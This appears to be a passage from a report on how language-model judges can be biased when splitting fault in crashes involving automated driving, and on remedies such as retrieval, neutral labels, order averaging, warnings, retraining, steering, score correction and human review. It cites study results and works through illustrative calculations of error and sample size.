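TrafficRAG starts with a video of the crash. A vision-language model, which can process images as well as text, writes a description of the scene, the people and vehicles involved, the order of events, and any facts that bear on liability. The system uses this description to search 265 traffic provisions and 671 past cases. Each document gets the score

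0.6 × similarity in meaning + 0.4 × keyword match,

with both parts scaled to run from 0 to 1. The system then pairs provisions with cases and keeps the pairs that fit the facts and agree with each other about liability. Finally, the language model Qwen3-Max writes a report that divides the fault and has to base its conclusions on the retrieved material.

The researchers built a dataset of 1,584 accidents and used a held-out part of it to measure how far the system's shares of blame were from the reference shares. If the reference split is 70/30 and the system gives 60/40, the error is 10 points.

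| What the system retrieved | Average error in fault shares |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.8 points |
| Traffic provisions only | 23.6 |
| Past cases only | 15.7 |
| Both | 10.4 |
| Both, keeping only pairs that agree | 5.5 |

These gains are large, and they concern actual percentages of fault. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the comparison systems, had an error of only 7.3 points, so TrafficRAG beat a strong model by much less than it beat its own stripped-down version.

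Giving TrafficRAG past cases reduced its error more than giving it the law. This is probably because a traffic rule sets who must give way, but rarely whether a driver who breaks it bears 60% or 70% of the blame. The system therefore takes its percentages from earlier decisions, which Li and colleagues warn may be biased. If most of the stored cases involve two human drivers, the search may also return poor matches for a crash under shared control. Li and colleagues say that TrafficRAG's reports need human review.

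Models can also fail to use the rules they are given. *KDASO* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied disputes at the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, such as who was responsible for a canceled trip. As more rules were added to the prompt, the model QwQ-32B left a larger share of them unmentioned in its reasoning, and its accuracy fell. A model can apply a rule without mentioning it, so this share is only a rough measure of how many rules went unused.

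Other rules failed because they were vague or out of date. One required the model to check whether a driver had made too many detours but didn't specify which evidence to use. None covered a new fraud in which drivers faked their GPS position to claim they had arrived on time and the passenger had not shown up, so the model cleared those drivers.

Cheng and colleagues had a model draft new rules from groups of similar recent cases, rewrite rules that led to inconsistent reasoning, and supply only the rules that seemed relevant to each dispute. For canceled reservations, 80% of QwQ-32B's findings of ordinary liability were correct, up from 39%. For appeals against cancellations, that share barely changed (72% to 73%), but the model found many more of the people who were liable. DiDi accepted only 40% of the drafted rules as new and consistent with its policies, so a claims department should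 read such rules before adopting them.

### Neutral labels

An insurer could replace "the driver" and "the driving system" with "Party A" and "Party B", so that the labels don't show the model which party is human. This is easy to do, but a log entry about a sensor reading would still reveal which party is the machine, and removing every such clue would remove much of the evidence. Removing a detail can also create a new bias. When Huang and colleagues removed claimants' names from vehicle claims, GPT-4o stopped favoring one group and began to favor another.

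Applying the law may also require the hidden facts. Without knowing who designed the system, the model can't consider a product defect or decide which company is responsible for Party B. It also can't tell whether Party A was a passenger, an employee or a supervisor with a duty to step in. One compromise is to use neutral labels while the model works out who did what and when, then reveal the identities before it applies the law. Bias could return in the second step, but comparing the model's answers before and after the reveal would at least show where the bias appeared.

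*COFT* (2026) reports that constraining a model's reasoning as it writes gives a better balance of low bias and useful answers than neutral rewriting. The main results come from old models, such as Llama 2, and concern social biases rather than fault.

### Averaging over orders and wordings

If a model blames whichever party the form lists first, the insurer can ask twice, with the order reversed, and average the answers. Let s be the driver's fair share, p the points added when the driver comes first and removed when the driver comes last, and g the points added because the other party is a machine. The average is

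[(s + g + p) + (s + g − p)] / 2 = s + g.

Averaging a model's answers over both orders cancels the effect of order but not the bias against the human, which is the same in both answers. Averaging over wordings likewise can't correct a blame bias that appears in every version. Both kinds of averaging do make an audit less noisy and a verdict less arbitrary.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found the same limit when five models compared pairs of chatbot answers. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means always favoring one side, the preference for the first answer was at most 0.04, so reversing the order had little to fix. The preference for answers with formatting such as headings and bullet points was as high as 0.76, and reversing the order does nothing about that. (Huang found larger order effects on moral dilemmas, so an insurer should measure them on its own form.)

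Combining reversed orders with scoring criteria and step-by-step reasoning raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but had no significant effect on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a model's answers in the two orders disagreed, Soumik recorded a tie. Applying that rule to fault would produce 50/50 splits that reflect the model's inconsistency rather than the parties' conduct.

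### Warning the model

The simplest remedy is to tell the model about the bias. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models and seven biases in judging answers, such as preferring longer ones. It also tested having the model give a verdict, check it for signs of the bias, and decide again.

Self-examination improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias, by up to 15 percentage points. It worked less well on authority bias, where a wrong answer came with invented citations. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 79% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 84% after self-examination and 91% with a warning. In many of the cases self-examination failed to fix, the model identified the citation as fake but still described its verdict as unbiased. Warning the model in advance avoids that problem, although it slightly worsened some other results.

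Authority bias is relevant when a claims file contains an engineer's letter or an analysis program's conclusion. But the questions in this study had correct answers, so the researchers could see whether a warning helped. A warning about fault, such as "don't blame the human too much", doesn't specify how much is too much. A model might respond by assigning less fault to every driver, including those who deserve the blame. An insurer that adds a warning should run the audit again and separately check crashes that were entirely the driver's fault.

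### Training on matched pairs

If the insurer can retrain the model, it can use matched pairs for training as well as testing. Suppose that a model gives a driver 62% beside a machine and 50% beside a human, and that the insurer has decided the two should be equal. Training could add the penalty

½ × (62 − 50)² = 72,

which reaches zero only when the shares are equal. They could become equal at 50%, at 62%, or because the model has started giving everyone 50%. The training must therefore also reward correct answers, which brings back the question of the target.

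Demir and colleagues applied a penalty of this form to their pairs of prompts, using the quality scores of written answers instead of percentages. They found that ordinary training for helpfulness widened the differences by race and gender in a model with 4 billion parameters, partly because the reward model, which scores answers during training, gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt described a white person or a man. The best version of their method scored both sets of answers under the same prompt, after swapping words such as "he" and "she". Their methods slowed the growth of the bias but did not prevent it.

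Another of their methods made the model's word choices similar for both prompts. This method did well on multiple-choice tests of bias but much worse on free-form answers. A fault-judging model trained only on percentages could similarly assign equal shares of fault and still write reasons that are harsher on the human.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, trained judge models on wrong answers that had been altered to make them more attractive, for example with confident wording or false citations. Before training, such features led a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to reverse 26.9% of its correct judgments. After training, it reversed 10.8%. The same training without the altered answers reduced the figure only to 20.7%, so the altered answers accounted for much of the improvement.

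The best mix had one doctored example for every four ordinary ones. With equal numbers of each, resistance to bias was slightly worse, and agreement with human preferences on one general test fell from 60.7% to 53.2%. An insurer that trained a model mostly on human-machine pairs might likewise make it fairer between drivers and machines but worse at reading claims.

### Adjusting internal states

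Yu and colleagues changed small models' verdicts using activation steering, which pushes a model's internal states toward or away from a concept such as obligation. In principle, an engineer could use this technique on a model that overestimates drivers' obligations. But steering the model away from "obligation" could lower the blame it assigns to anyone who had a duty, including the manufacturer.

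*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) shows that steering can overcorrect. The researchers tried to stop models from favoring their own text when it was not better. Three of their four adjustments reversed 97% of the biased choices, but also reversed many choices in which the model's own text deserved to win. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites evidence that the same adjustment can work on some inputs but fail or have the opposite effect on others. As its title indicates, steering may also cause harmful behavior unrelated to its purpose. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which an insurer using a commercial model usually doesn't have.

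### Subtracting the bias

An insurer that can't change the model can still change its numbers. Suppose that an audit includes equally many crashes caused by the driver alone, by the driving system alone, and by both. It finds that the model gives drivers 12 points too many on average, so the insurer subtracts 12 from every driver's share. In this invented example, the correct shares are known:

| Who erred | Driver's correct share | Model's answer | After subtracting 12 | Remaining error |
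|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 90% | 90% | 78% | 12 too low |
| System only | 5% | 17% | 5% | None |
| Both | 50% | 74% | 62% | 12 too high |

The model was right about crashes that only the driver caused, but the correction wrongly shifts 12 points of blame from those drivers to someone else. On a $100,000 loss, either the manufacturer pays $12,000 more for a crash in which its system did nothing wrong, or an injured pedestrian recovers $12,000 less. Drivers who shared the fault still get 12 points too many. Because the two errors average to zero, auditors who checked only the average would conclude that the problem was solved.

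Judge models have a similar bias toward certain scores. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) describes measuring which numbers a model favors by asking it for random ones, then making the favored numbers less likely when it scores text. This worked better than existing methods on four tasks, but the researchers noted that some scores were already accurate and would have been better left unadjusted.

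Subtracting 0, 12 or 24 points depending on who erred would fix every row of the table, but estimating three corrections requires more data than estimating one. With 200 cases and a standard deviation of 20 points within each type, the overall average has a standard error of about 1.4 points, as in the earlier audit example. Each type has only about 67 cases, so its standard error is 20/√67 ≈ 2.4 points, and its correction could easily be off by 5 points. Estimating all three corrections as precisely as the overall one requires 200 cases of each type, or 600 in total. If the bias also depends on whether the driver was steering or supervising, the total rises to 1,200.

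The insurer must also know who erred before it can choose a correction, and the parties often disagree about that. If only the driver erred but the model classifies the crash as one in which both did, the correction could take 24 points off the 90% share the driver should bear, leaving 66%.

### Who supplies the judge and who takes the machine's share

A company should not supply the model that judges whether its own driving system was at fault, because it has an interest in the result and could train the model to be lenient toward its products. Using another developer's model removes that conflict, but there is little evidence that it would otherwise change the verdicts much. When Yin and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 that the verdict it was examining came from another model, not itself, its accuracy after reconsidering changed by at most 0.8 percentage points. Another developer's model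 would probably share the general preference for AI-written text, and may have learned the same attitudes toward drivers from similar training data.

Naming a party to receive the machine's share of the blame is a more direct remedy for blame leakage, in which some of that share ends up with the victim or user. Nguyen and colleagues told their mock jurors that the AI could not bear fault, but did not tell them who should take its share. A claims form could include a rule that any failure by the driving system counts as a failure by the company that operates it. Alternatively, the model could assign the system a share, and ordinary software could then add it to the company's share without changing anyone else's.

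Moving the share this way prevents leakage, but it doesn't help if the model assigned too little blame to the system to begin with. Before running the model, the insurer should also use the law and the contracts to identify the right party, which may be the developer, the operator or an owner who ignored a safety update. Naming the wrong party would send the whole share to the wrong place every time.

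### Human review and appeal

No published experiment seems to have tested whether adjusters or arbitrators correct a fault split proposed by a language model or drift toward it. The best evidence comes from research on anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have already seen. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie gave hypothetical cases to more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Judges awarded more compensation when they knew about a legal cap on damages, and a plaintiff's mention of an award on a court TV show also influenced them. If such numbers affect experienced judges, a model's proposed 62% share of fault could well affect an adjuster with a long queue of claims.

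Moving toward the model's number is not always a mistake, since a good model's estimate contains information. An insurer can measure the pull by giving adjusters the same files with different proposals:

pull = (average final share after a proposal of 62% − average after 50%) / 12.

If the adjusters settle on averages of 59% and 53%, the pull is 0.5, and half of a 12-point bias remains after the review. Asking adjusters to write down their own split before they see the model's should reduce the pull, though they may still revise their split afterward.

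A lack of complaints about human review is weak evidence that reviewers are catching errors, because people may trust a review that does very little. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants that compared sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions by a human, by an algorithm, and by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Participants thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer eliminated that difference overall, even when the reviewer barely examined the recommendation.

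Training reviewers may help, but it can also make them rely more on the model. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to different combinations of training and access to an AI assistant. Judges who received both the assistant and training tailored to it were more likely to use it. Because people can use an assistant more without using it more carefully, a training course for adjusters should include deliberately wrong proposals and measure how many of them the adjusters catch.

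Reviewing every claim carefully would take up much of the time that the model saves, so insurers need a way to choose which claims to review. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with a model that divides cancer patients' treatment histories into stages. The paper's method used clinicians' earlier corrections to choose which patients to review. In simulations with 136 patients, clinicians using this method had to review 44.6% of patients to bring the remaining errors down to 5%, compared with 62.2% when the model's stated confidence guided the choice and 81.9% when the choice was random.

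Even the best method sent nearly half the patients to a clinician. Confidence may also be a worse guide to bias than to ordinary errors, because a model can be highly confident in an unfair judgment. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) lists when to send a claim to a human as one of the questions that still need research. Until there is an answer, an insurer could have people review every claim in which a person shared control with a machine, plus a random sample of the rest.

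Only drivers who suspect a problem will appeal, and rereading one file won't reveal a bias. The insurer could instead run two versions of the driver's file through the model, the original and one with a second human in place of the driving system. Because the model's answers vary, it would run each version several times. If the difference within one pair of answers has a standard deviation of 9 points from random variation, averaging ten pairs reduces the uncertainty to 9/√10 ≈ 2.8 points. A 12-point average difference would be a good reason for a person to decide the split of fault from scratch, without seeing the model's number.
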